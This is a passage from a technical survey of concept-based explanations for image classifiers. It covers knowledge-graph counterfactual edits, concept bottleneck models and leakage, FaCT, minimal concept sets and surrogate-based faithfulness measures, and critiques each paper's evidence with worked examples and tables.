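Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose your Data Wisely*, avoid the difficulty by editing the description of the image instead of the image itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe every image in the explanation dataset with concepts from a knowledge graph, and run the classifier on all of them.
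2. For each pair of images, find the cheapest set of edits that turns one description into the other. An edit can replace, delete or insert a concept or a relation.
3. Given an image and a target class, pick the image with that label whose description is cheapest to reach. The edits that lead to it are the explanation.

The edit distance for replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in the graph's hierarchy. Suppose cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. Replacing "cat" with "dog" then takes two steps, and replacing "cat" with "ant" takes four. Above "animal" is a top node that stands for anything at all, and the edit distance for inserting or deleting a concept is the number of steps between it and that node.

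| Edit | Path through the hierarchy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace cat with mammal | cat – mammal | 1 |
| Replace cat with dog | cat – mammal – dog | 2 |
| Replace cat with ant | cat – mammal – animal – insect – ant | 4 |
| Insert or delete animal | animal – top | 1 |
| Insert or delete cat | cat – mammal – animal – top | 3 |

When two descriptions contain several concepts, the program pairs the concepts in one with those in the other to minimize the total cost. Users can also set their own costs, such as an infinite cost for changing a person from old to young, so that no explanation suggests it.

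In the researchers' example, the classifier labels an image of an animal in a forest "wild animal" and an image of an animal in a bedroom "domestic animal". The descriptions of the two images differ in a single concept, so the explanation is to replace "forest" with "bedroom". A user would read this as "if the animal were in a bedroom instead of a forest, the classifier would label it a domestic animal".

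Dervakos and colleagues concede that there is no way to know whether this is true, because nobody has edited the pixels and run the classifier on the result. They call their explanations guaranteed to be valid because the edits always lead to a real image with the target label. That guarantee covers the bedroom photograph, but not an edited version of the forest photograph. Both descriptions use only the general term "animal", so the first photograph could show a wolf and the second a cat, and the classifier might have responded to the species rather than the setting. More detailed annotations would have produced two edits, wolf to cat and forest to bedroom, without showing which one affected the classification.

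As a follow-up, the researchers suggest giving the classifier photographs of wild animals in bedrooms. They are also experimenting with generative models to make the edits on the image itself, which would test the explanation in the way described in the section on removing parts.

For a car classifier, the annotations would need pruning first. If they include the word "car", the smallest edit that leads to an image labelled "boat" may be to replace the car with a boat, which would be uninformative because it changes the whole object. If that word is removed, the nearest boat photograph might differ in its wheels, windows and road all at once.

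### Adding up the edits

To describe a whole class, Dervakos and colleagues collect the explanations for many images and compute how often each concept y appears in the edits:

Importance(y) = (edits that introduce y − edits that remove y) / |G|

G contains one explanation for each starting image. Suppose we explain four images labelled "wild animal", with "domestic animal" as the target. Two explanations introduce a bedroom and one removes a bedroom, so the importance of "bedroom" is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. If two explanations remove a forest and none introduces one, the importance of "forest" is −0.5.

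The sign of a concept's importance is easy to misread. When the researchers applied the method to a classifier that detects COVID-19 from cough recordings, they described "symptom" as the concept that edits most often insert to change "negative" to "positive". But its importance is −1.298, which by their own formula means that the edits usually remove it. Reversing all the signs wouldn't fix this, because the values for "female" (0.25) and "male" (−0.254) already match their finding that 42% of the women in the training data had COVID-19, compared with 27% of the men.

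### What 33 evaluators compared

Dervakos and colleagues had 33 people evaluate their method on photographs of birds. Each evaluator saw a bird and two counterfactual images of other species, one retrieved by the method and the other by a rival method that needs access to the network's layers. The evaluators chose the bird that more closely resembled the original, ignoring posture and background.

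| Classifier | Chose the annotation-based method | Chose the rival | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.9% | 14.7% | 50.4% |
| VGG-16 | 23.7% | 13.7% | 62.7% |

The method did at least as well as its rival without using the network's internals. But it retrieves birds by comparing their annotated features, which is much the same thing the evaluators were asked to judge. The researchers conclude that users find their explanations understandable and satisfactory, although the evaluators only compared pictures of birds. Like the ratings of OCCAM's reports, the study can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

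### Why the computer rooms were full of people

The researchers then explained a scene classifier trained on Places, a large collection of labelled scenes. They used photographs from COCO, whose annotations list the objects in each image, and took the hierarchy from WordNet. The most common edits for changing "bedroom" to "kitchen" removed beds, other furniture and dogs, and added refrigerators and other appliances. The edits for changing "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" mostly added animals. In one case the only edit was to add a cat, and the image it led to was a bedroom that the classifier had mislabelled.

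That is a good lead, but the choice of images alone can produce similar patterns. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues describe a forerunner of the method and an experiment with the same kind of classifier. When the target was "computer room", the edits very often added people but never computers. They found that most of the images labelled "computer room" showed people in rooms that looked like laboratories, and concluded that people mattered more to the classifier than laptops.

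However, they had selected their COCO images by the objects in them. Every image had either a bed or a dining table, a person, and a pizza or wine glass. An image without a bed therefore always contained a person. If the nearest "computer room" image had no bed, the edits had to add a person whenever the original bedroom had no person in it, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

Dervakos and colleagues recognise that a biased explanation dataset could produce such findings. They repeated the veterinarian experiment with Visual Genome, got very similar results, and concluded that the biases came from the classifier. But Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO, so the two collections aren't independent. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one set of annotations, but it can't rule out a bias in the photographs. Photographs from an unrelated source would be a better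 check.

### Riding a bicycle or standing next to it

Lists of objects leave out how the objects are related, so a person riding a bicycle and a person standing next to one have the same list. Dervakos and colleagues partly solve this by attaching relations to concepts, so that a description can include "rides a wheeled vehicle". They collected 190 photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people near parked ones, and used a program to extract the relations. Adding "rides a wheeled vehicle" was by far the most common edit for changing "pedestrian" to "driver". They had sorted the photographs into the two classes by hand, so this shows that the method can find a relation, not that a classifier uses it.

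Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, keep the whole scene graph, in which nodes are objects and links are the relations between them. Finding the smallest set of edits that turns one graph into another is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very rapidly with graph size, and the method has to compare many pairs. To avoid computing exact edits for every pair, they train a graph neural network to represent each graph as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar graphs. They report that their counterfactuals beat earlier methods in measurements and human judgements. A more detailed description can distinguish more cases, but the method still compares existing images, so it cannot separate cues that always occur together.

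### Rules that someone can test by masking

CoReX combines rules with an intervention, although it needs access to the network's activations. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) treat each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept. They keep the filters that contribute most to the label and locate where in the image each one contributes. They then compute spatial relations, such as "above" or "right of". A program called Aleph searches for rules that cover the images with one label and none of the others. People can name the concepts by looking at the image regions where they contribute most. One example rule is that an object is a teapot and not a vase if it has a spout to the right of a handle.

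To test the rules, they first set to zero only the filters that contributed little, then also those that appeared in the rules. They measured the network's F1 score each time.

| Task | Agreement of rules with network | Filters in rules | F1, minor filters masked | F1, rule filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces, training images | 98.6% | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Normal or scrambled faces, test images | 99.8% | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
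| Female or male faces, test images | 99.8% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots or vases | 99.7% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, test images | 99.8% | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For the scrambled faces, the large drop is good evidence that the network uses the filters in the rules. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison that masks the same number of other high-contributing filters. For the teapots, the rules matched the network's predictions on nearly every image, yet masking all their filters left the F1 score unchanged, so the network didn't need those filters to label the images correctly, though its confidence may have fallen.

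High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a rule describes what the network does. Finzel and colleagues also seem to have measured agreement on the same images that Aleph learned the rules from. Aleph can store an image as a special case when no general rule covers it, which makes high agreement on those images easier to reach.

They also asked four bird experts to rank explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. The experts preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows but very little for blackbirds.

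Masking tests whether the network needs certain filters, but not whether it needs the spatial relation between them. Zeroing the spout filter removes the spout wherever it is. A simple test of the teapot rule would be to mirror the photograph, which puts the spout to the left of the handle. If the label stayed the same, the network wouldn't need the spout to be on the right. Finzel and colleagues note that this rule holds only for teapots that face right.

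## Making the prediction pass through named concepts

Someone who can replace the classifier can build one that computes its label from scores for named concepts. They can then check with simple arithmetic whether it relies on its "wheel" score, but it is harder to know whether that score measures wheels.

### A label computed from concept scores

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model that works in two steps:

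ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first function, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores. The second, f, computes the label from that list and nothing else. Suppose g gives a photograph of a car 0.9 for wheel, 0.8 for windscreen and 0.1 for hull, and f is a weighted sum:

S(car) = 3 · 0.9 + 2 · 0.8 − 2 · 0.1 = 4.1

S(boat) = −2 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.1 = −0.6

The softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.99. Setting the wheel score to zero changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.2, and the probability falls to 0.55. The model relies on its wheel score but still predicts "car" without it. Koh and colleagues emphasise that this intervention changes the model's predicted concept, not the concept in reality. Removing the wheel from the photograph might also change the windscreen score.

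They compare three ways of training the model:

- **Independent:** train g on images with concept labels, and train f separately on the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** train both together to minimise the label error plus a multiple of the concept error.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model mislabelled 19.9%, the independent model 24.0% and an ordinary network 17.5%. On knee x-rays, all three kinds of bottleneck model did about as well as the ordinary network.

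The bird concepts were labelled by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every photograph of a crow got the label "black wings". A knowledge graph would also assign labels by class, so "car has part wheel" would mark every car photograph as containing a wheel, even if the wheels were hidden. The function g could then learn to score "wheel" by recognising cars from any cue, including the road.

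### Converting a trained classifier

Training from scratch needs concept labels for every training image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by keeping a trained network's feature extractor and replacing only its final stage:

1. Choose the concepts. One option is to query ConceptNet for each class's parts, properties, materials and broader types. For "truck", this returns "bumper" and "roof", among others.
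2. Find a direction in the activations for each concept. This can be a concept activation vector, trained on 50 pairs of images. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's encoding of the concept's name works too.
3. Score each image by how far its activations extend along each direction.
4. Train a weighted sum from these scores to the classes, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero.

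| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Converted, 170 concepts learned from labelled images | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| Converted, ConceptNet concepts through CLIP | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, plus a residual | 87.4% | 69.1% |

ConceptNet supplied 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. The queries don't include locations, so "road" is unlikely to be on the list. They include broader types, though, so "vehicle" could explain "truck", much as "parrot" explained "macaw" in OCCAM's report.

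The residual in the last row is a second predictor that works directly from the activations and adds its result to the scores. It recovers most of the lost accuracy by bypassing the concepts, so the concept weights, though unchanged, no longer account for the whole prediction. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a similar design as less faithful to the bottleneck, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a bypass can substantially reduce accuracy.

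Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether people could correct a converted model by editing its weights. They trained models on photographs in which a class always appeared with an unrelated object, such as keyboards with a cat, and tested them on photographs without that object. Thirty volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that seemed wrong. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. This is good evidence that the concept names carried some meaning in the converted models, although the researchers caution that the weights may not equal the concepts' causal effects.

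### Training a classifier to agree with experts

*EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) uses a knowledge graph during training. Its classifier identifies the architectural style of a historic façade. A detector draws boxes around 14 kinds of element, such as horseshoe arches, and adds up its confidence for each kind. A small network then predicts one of four styles from the 14 totals. In the expert knowledge graph, an element has the value +1 for each style it is typical of and −1 for the others.

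During training, they compare the graph with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs according to the average effect of including each one. The mismatch for style k and element j is

β = max(0, −graph(k, j) · SHAP(k, j))

Suppose a flat arch adds 0.2 to the prediction "Renaissance", but the graph has −1 for that pair. Then β is 0.2, and one version of the method multiplies the detector's error on flat arches in Renaissance photographs by 1.2. If the graph had +1, β would be zero and the method would leave that error unchanged.

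Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report a 3.6% improvement over an earlier classifier for the same photographs. The distance between the classifier's attributions and the expert graph fell from 0.93 to 0.55, where zero means full agreement. That distance measures how closely the explanation matches what experts expect, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The penalty applies to the detector, not to the small network that treated the flat arch as evidence for the wrong style, so the mismatch could shrink because the detector changes what it labels as a flat arch.

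Treating a missing link as −1 is reasonable for a complete graph of 14 elements and four styles, but risky for a general graph. ConceptNet, for example, lists "windshield" under "automobile" but not "car", so this method could train a car classifier not to count windshields as evidence.

### When the wheel score contains more than wheels

A bottleneck model's label depends only on its concept scores, but its explanations can still be unfaithful, because a score named "wheel" can carry information about other things. This problem is called leakage. Suppose g gives cars a wheel score of about 0.97 and trucks about 0.93. Both have wheels, so the true concept can't distinguish them. Yet f can separate them by putting a boundary at 0.95, and the explanation would attribute the label to wheels.

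Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on knee x-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis. They trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Lower errors are better:

| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
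| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, and far better than the concept's true value allows, so the concept's score must have carried other information about the grade. The independent and sequential models performed much more like the predictor given true values, because their g was not trained to predict the grade.

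The researchers also made heatmaps for the concepts in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in the independent model. They acknowledge that the heatmap methods may explain these results. Labelling concepts by species could also explain them, because any feature that identifies the species then predicts its wing pattern.

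High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy on concepts and labels but different amounts of leakage. It measures how much more can be learned about the label from a predicted concept than from its true value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to four designs and reports 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.108 for the design with the most leakage. The lowest score was 0.002, but only because that design predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

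*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a more intuitive test. It ranks the concepts by how closely they relate to the label, then predicts the label from the least related ones, once with their true values and once with the model's scores. For example, knowing whether a vehicle is red or dirty does little to help distinguish a car from a boat. If the model's scores for "red" and "dirty" separate cars from boats much better than the true values do, the scores are leaking extra information about the label.

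One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before computing the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the use of unrounded scores, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that unrounded scores add beyond the rounded ones. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.97 and 0.93, but it wouldn't help if g gave a wheel score of 1 to every picture of a road.

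### Random concepts that classify almost as well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) test whether the scores in converted models detect the concepts they are named after. They call scores faithful if those scores match the true concepts in the images the classifier is meant for. This differs from requiring the scores to reflect what the original classifier computes.

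When random directions replaced the concept directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the original network as the number of directions grew. Models with real concepts, including lists from Broden and ConceptNet, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its score for "car" is 3a₁ + a₂. We draw two arbitrary directions and call them "wheel" and "door":

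wheel = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

door = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

Then 2.6 · wheel + 1.8 · door equals 3a₁ + a₂ exactly, so the converted model reproduces the original score. Its weights look like an explanation, but the names mean nothing. A real network has far more activations, but they tend to vary in relatively few independent ways, so a moderate number of random directions can preserve most of the information.

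Since accuracy doesn't show whether the names are right, the researchers ran a test on Elements, the artificial images of coloured and textured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues used. The task was to sort single-shape images into 36 classes. Because known concepts define the classes, the researchers could replace the trained f with the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the scores match their names, this rule should classify the images correctly.

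| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy, trained f | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several shapes, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several shapes, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
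| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is an image model used here much like CLIP. Grounding DINO is a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The trained f was almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the correct rule barely beat random guessing (about 3%).

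The two measures of the concepts sometimes disagree. In the second row, the concept directions were nearly identical to the correct ones, so the problem is probably misplaced cut-offs between "present" and "absent". In the last row, the 85% overstates how well the concepts are detected. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so a detector that usually misses a concept can still be right most of the time.

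Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of bad scores. One is that the example images differ from the task's images, as in the fourth row. They estimate this difference without concept labels for the task by training a simple classifier on activations to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily the sets could be separated, the worse the concept scores transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for transfer between bird photographs and Broden. Someone converting a car classifier could run the same check on their wheel pictures and car photographs.

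The other cause is systematic labelling errors. For the kind of linear model they analyse, wrong labels do no harm on average if

E[(given label − true label) · activation] = 0

for every concept and activation. Random errors satisfy this, which is why a quarter of the labels could be wrong with little effect. But if a labelling model marks "wheel" whenever it sees a road, its errors go with the activations for roads, and the wheel score learns to detect roads.

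The researchers suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. On Elements, this puts Grounding DINO first, with an average correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But Grounding DINO's labels led to the worst result with the correct rule, so the ranking is a poor guide here. Computing the ranking also requires the true concept labels.

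The researchers note that models trained on natural photographs may perform poorly on geometric shapes against white backgrounds. The 4% therefore probably exaggerates the problem for photographs. They also found systematic errors in bird photographs, but had no correct rule to test there.

Leakage is a separate problem from wrong concept scores. In the first row of the table, the trained f used leaked information although the concept scores were perfect. The correct rule has no leakage by the measure used, even when the scores it receives are wrong.

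### The converted model is a different classifier

A converted model may reveal little about the classifier it replaced, even if its concept scores are perfect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the new final stage to predict the true labels, not to imitate the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, the version with labelled concepts was 11 points less accurate than the original, so the two must disagree on at least 11% of the images.

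The two models may also agree for different reasons. If someone converts classifier A using only the parts of a car, the new model can use the wheels even if classifier A ignored them. Its explanation would then be correct for the new model but wrong for classifier A. This matters to someone investigating a mistake classifier A made, but not to someone who deploys the new model.

### Discovered concepts with exact contributions

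*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) learns its concepts instead of choosing them in advance. It starts from a B-cos network, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the image. It then inserts a sparse autoencoder into one of the layers. This small network rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned collection, and these patterns are the concepts. The collection holds 8,192 or 16,384 of them, and usually no more than 32 are active at any position in the image.

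The rest of the network receives only the combined patterns, so nothing bypasses the concepts. The score for a class is exactly the sum of their contributions:

S(car) = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

Each concept's activation can also be divided exactly among the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Another concept responds to wheels and is shared by several classes.

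Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. In a user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated each concept most and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the B-cos network's own channels. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. However, that comparison focused on concepts rated 2.5 or lower without highlighting, and ratings chosen for being low tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement even without highlighting.

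The researchers also deleted concepts in order of their contributions. The class score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance, which suggests that the contributions identify concepts the network needs. But in early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that are active in every image and probably represent the average activations. The contributions still did better than the other measures when the researchers kept these concepts.

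Removing a concept can change the score by a different amount than the concept's exact contribution, because the weights depend on the image. Suppose wheels and windows each have an activation of 1, and the weight on each equals their total activation, 2. Each contributes 2 points to a score of 4. Removing the wheels lowers the total activation to 1, and with it the weight on windows. The score falls to 1, a loss of 3 points instead of 2.

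### What is lost without names

As with ACE, discovering the concepts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to list, such as tarmac under cars. FaCT found concepts for shorelines and, in bird photographs, for branches and water.

But several concepts may respond to wheels, just as several neurons can, and some of those concepts may also respond to the road. Some of FaCT's concepts made little sense to the volunteers. The set of concepts also depends on the training settings. Autoencoders trained with different limits on the number of active concepts learned overlapping but not identical concepts, with similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.76 in the two layers tested.

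Names can be added afterwards, but this brings back the risk of mislabelling. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name six concepts in a photograph of basketball that the network had labelled "volleyball". Even after they picked the best of three suggestions for each, a concept for limbs was called "flexible". Two others got the class names "basketball" and "volleyball", which explain as little as GPT-4's "Kitchen" did. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts first, from the activations of a converted model, and then uses language models that can process images to describe them.

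The practical way to study the effect of wheels with FaCT is to find every concept whose highlighted pixels fall on wheels, delete those concepts together, and compare the scores for "car" and "boat". The pixel maps would show whether any of these concepts also respond to the road.

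## Measuring how well a set of concepts accounts for the prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" if it finds wheels or windows. If the photograph shows both, removing only one doesn't change the label, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone, even though the classifier uses nothing else. An explanation that names several concepts should therefore be tested as a set. One approach removes concepts in groups to find the smallest groups that affect the prediction. Another recomputes the classifier's output from the explanation and measures the error.

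### Wheels or windows, wheels and windows

The minimal sets of Canizales and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, are either abductive, meaning they are enough to keep the label, or contrastive, meaning they are enough to change it. One photograph can have several of each.

| The classifier needs | Abductive sets | Contrastive sets | Removing only the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels or windows | {wheels}, {windows} | {wheels, windows} | label stays |
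| wheels and windows | {wheels, windows} | {wheels}, {windows} | label changes |

In both rows, every abductive set shares a concept with every contrastive set, as it must. If an abductive set and a contrastive set had no concept in common, erasing the contrastive set would leave the whole abductive set in place, and the label would have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible.

The main search algorithm uses this fact:

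1. Propose the smallest set that shares a concept with every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain an abductive set already found.
2. Erase every concept outside the proposed set from the activations and run the rest of the network.
3. If the label stays, drop concepts from the proposed set one at a time for as long as the label still stays. The result is an abductive set.
4. If the label changes, the erased concepts are enough to change it. Shrink that group in the same way to get a contrastive set.
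5. Repeat until there is nothing left to propose, or for at most 250 rounds.

For the classifier that needs wheels or windows, the first proposal is the empty set, so everything is erased. This changes the label, and shrinking the erased group gives {wheels, windows}. The next two proposals, {wheels} and {windows}, both keep the label, and the search ends.

### One test in place of 2²⁹⁹

One of the networks was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, including cars, trucks and ships. To build its vocabulary of 300 concepts, the researchers took common words from image captions, kept those in a core list from WordNet, and removed near-duplicates and words too close to the class names. They then chose the concepts with the strongest average activations. The directions came from CLIP's encodings of phrases such as "a photo of a wheel", and linear maps translated activations from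 the network to CLIP and back.

Strictly, {wheel} is sufficient only if the network keeps its original label no matter which of the other 299 concepts are erased, and checking every combination would take 2²⁹⁹ tests. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label. If this holds, a network that keeps its label with all 299 erased will also keep it with any subset of them erased, so one run is enough.

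The assumption can fail. For an image of a car parked by the sea, the network might output "car" from the wheels alone, "boat" once the sea is restored, and "car" again once the windows are restored too. The search would then wrongly report {wheels} as sufficient.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took the 50 sets that applied to the most images. For each set they picked five images, restored ten random concepts one after another, and checked the label each time. For correctly labelled cars, the label stayed the same in 72% of the checks. Across the eight groups of images they could test, the figure ranged from 53% to 99%. An abductive set for "car" therefore usually preserves the label, whereas the formal definition requires that it always do so.

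The definition of a contrastive set doesn't depend on the assumption. If erasing only part of a set already changes the label, that part is a smaller contrastive set. The shrinking step is less safe, because it drops one concept at a time and could miss a smaller set reachable only by dropping two at once.

### The sets found for "car"

The researchers compared three ways of erasing a concept. Their own method, Ortho, makes the smallest change to the activations that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other concepts' scores unchanged. When the concept directions are at right angles to each other, Ortho simply subtracts the activations' component along each erased direction. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a combination of a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones. LEACE changes the activations just enough that no linear probe can detect the concept.

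The table gives the most widely applicable sets for correctly labelled cars, with the share of images each applies to. A minus sign means the activations point away from the concept.

| Erasure method | Abductive sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | {flight −}, 88%; {taxi}, 86% | {drive, flight −, animal −, wild −, hunter −, farm −}, 19% |
| SpLiCE | {wagon, continental, golf, civic}, 17% | {civic}, 47% |
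| LEACE | none found | {wheel, barrier −}, 89%; {civic}, 88% |

Testing concepts one at a time would miss a set like {wheel, barrier −}. Because the set is minimal, erasing "wheel" alone should have left the label unchanged in those images, while erasing both concepts changed it.

I would not lean on it as evidence that this network relies on wheels, though.

The leading sets for the two other erasure methods do not include wheels, and it is unclear what erasing a negative "barrier" does to a picture of a car. The erasure may also have been incomplete. In a check on images with wheels and no ears, a separate wheel detector gave an average score of 0.92 before any erasure, 0.79 after the researchers erased "wheels", and 0.84 after they erased "ears", so most of the fall was not specific to wheels.

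Many of the other concepts are close to names for the class. A taxi is a car, and Civic and Golf are car models. Erasing them is like painting out the whole macaw in OCCAM's example, and it gives little evidence about which features of a car the network uses.

The large number of sets is another reason for caution. With Ortho and the most thorough search, each car image had on average about 550 abductive and 1,600 contrastive sets. Finding "wheel" in one of them would mean little, so the share of images a set covers matters more than whether it exists. The coverage results are encouraging. In each of the four groups of images the researchers examined most closely, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones.

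Canizales and colleagues also used an image generator to remove contrastive sets from the photographs themselves, such as the driver and the parking area around a car. The network kept its original label for 96% of the edited images. The removed concepts still had positive scores in the activations, and the researchers suggest that the network infers them from context. Another possibility is that the "driver" direction overlaps substantially with "car", so erasing it also removes evidence of the car that remains when only the driver is painted out. Under either explanation, these contrastive sets were poor predictors of how the network labels a photograph once the objects are removed.

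### Recomputing the scores from the explanation

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja remove nothing. They ask how closely someone could reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation alone. That takes a surrogate, a function s that turns the explanation E(x) of an image x into class scores. The explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate's output always equals the classifier's output f(x), and otherwise its error is

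error = average over images of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

where d measures the difference between two outputs. Their surrogate multiplies each concept's activation by its importance for the class and adds up the results:

ŷ(car) = importance₁ · activation₁ + importance₂ · activation₂ + …

The surrogate model is deliberately simple because it stands for the calculation a reader has to do in their head. A more complex surrogate could supply information that the explanation lacks, making the explanation seem to account for the prediction better than it does.

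They measure d in two ways. The score error is the absolute difference between scores, averaged over all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap.

In the three-class network from the first section, the wheel activation is 2. Suppose an explanation gets every importance right except that of wheels for "truck", which it sets to 0.5 instead of the network's weight of 1.5.

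| | Car | Truck | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surrogate's score | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's probability | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Surrogate's probability | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The score error is 2/3 and the probability error about 0.10. The surrogate picks the right class, and its score for "car" is exactly right, so checking only the predicted class would reveal no error. But a reader would wrongly conclude that wheels help this network tell cars from trucks.

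### A perfect score for random importances

Because nobody has a list of true explanations to check a measure of faithfulness against, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The explanations were for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. For the perfect explanation, they copied the network's last layer, making one concept per class. Each concept had the direction of its class's weight vector, and its importance was the vector's length. For the second explanation, they kept the directions but drew the importances at random, and for the third they drew both at random.

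They scored all three with their own measure, SURF, and with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. Each cell shows how often the surrogate's predicted class matched the network's, followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
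| Random importances and directions | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

Random importances scored perfectly on ICE's measure because its surrogate never uses the importances. The surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's own last layer. On ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, the fully random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one.

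SURF was the only measure to rank the three explanations correctly, but the check favours it. The perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate, so it had to score zero, and SURF's formula includes the importances, so randomising them had to worsen the score. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, so the result is stronger evidence against the measures that failed than for SURF.

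### Seven methods, none of them faithful

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, on the same ResNet-50.

| Method | Picks the network's class | Probability error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
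| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the fully random explanation in the earlier check. The sparse autoencoder did best here, but on VGG11, an older network, its probability error was 0.567 and it picked the network's class only 62% of the time. On a network that estimates people's ages, its estimates differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average.

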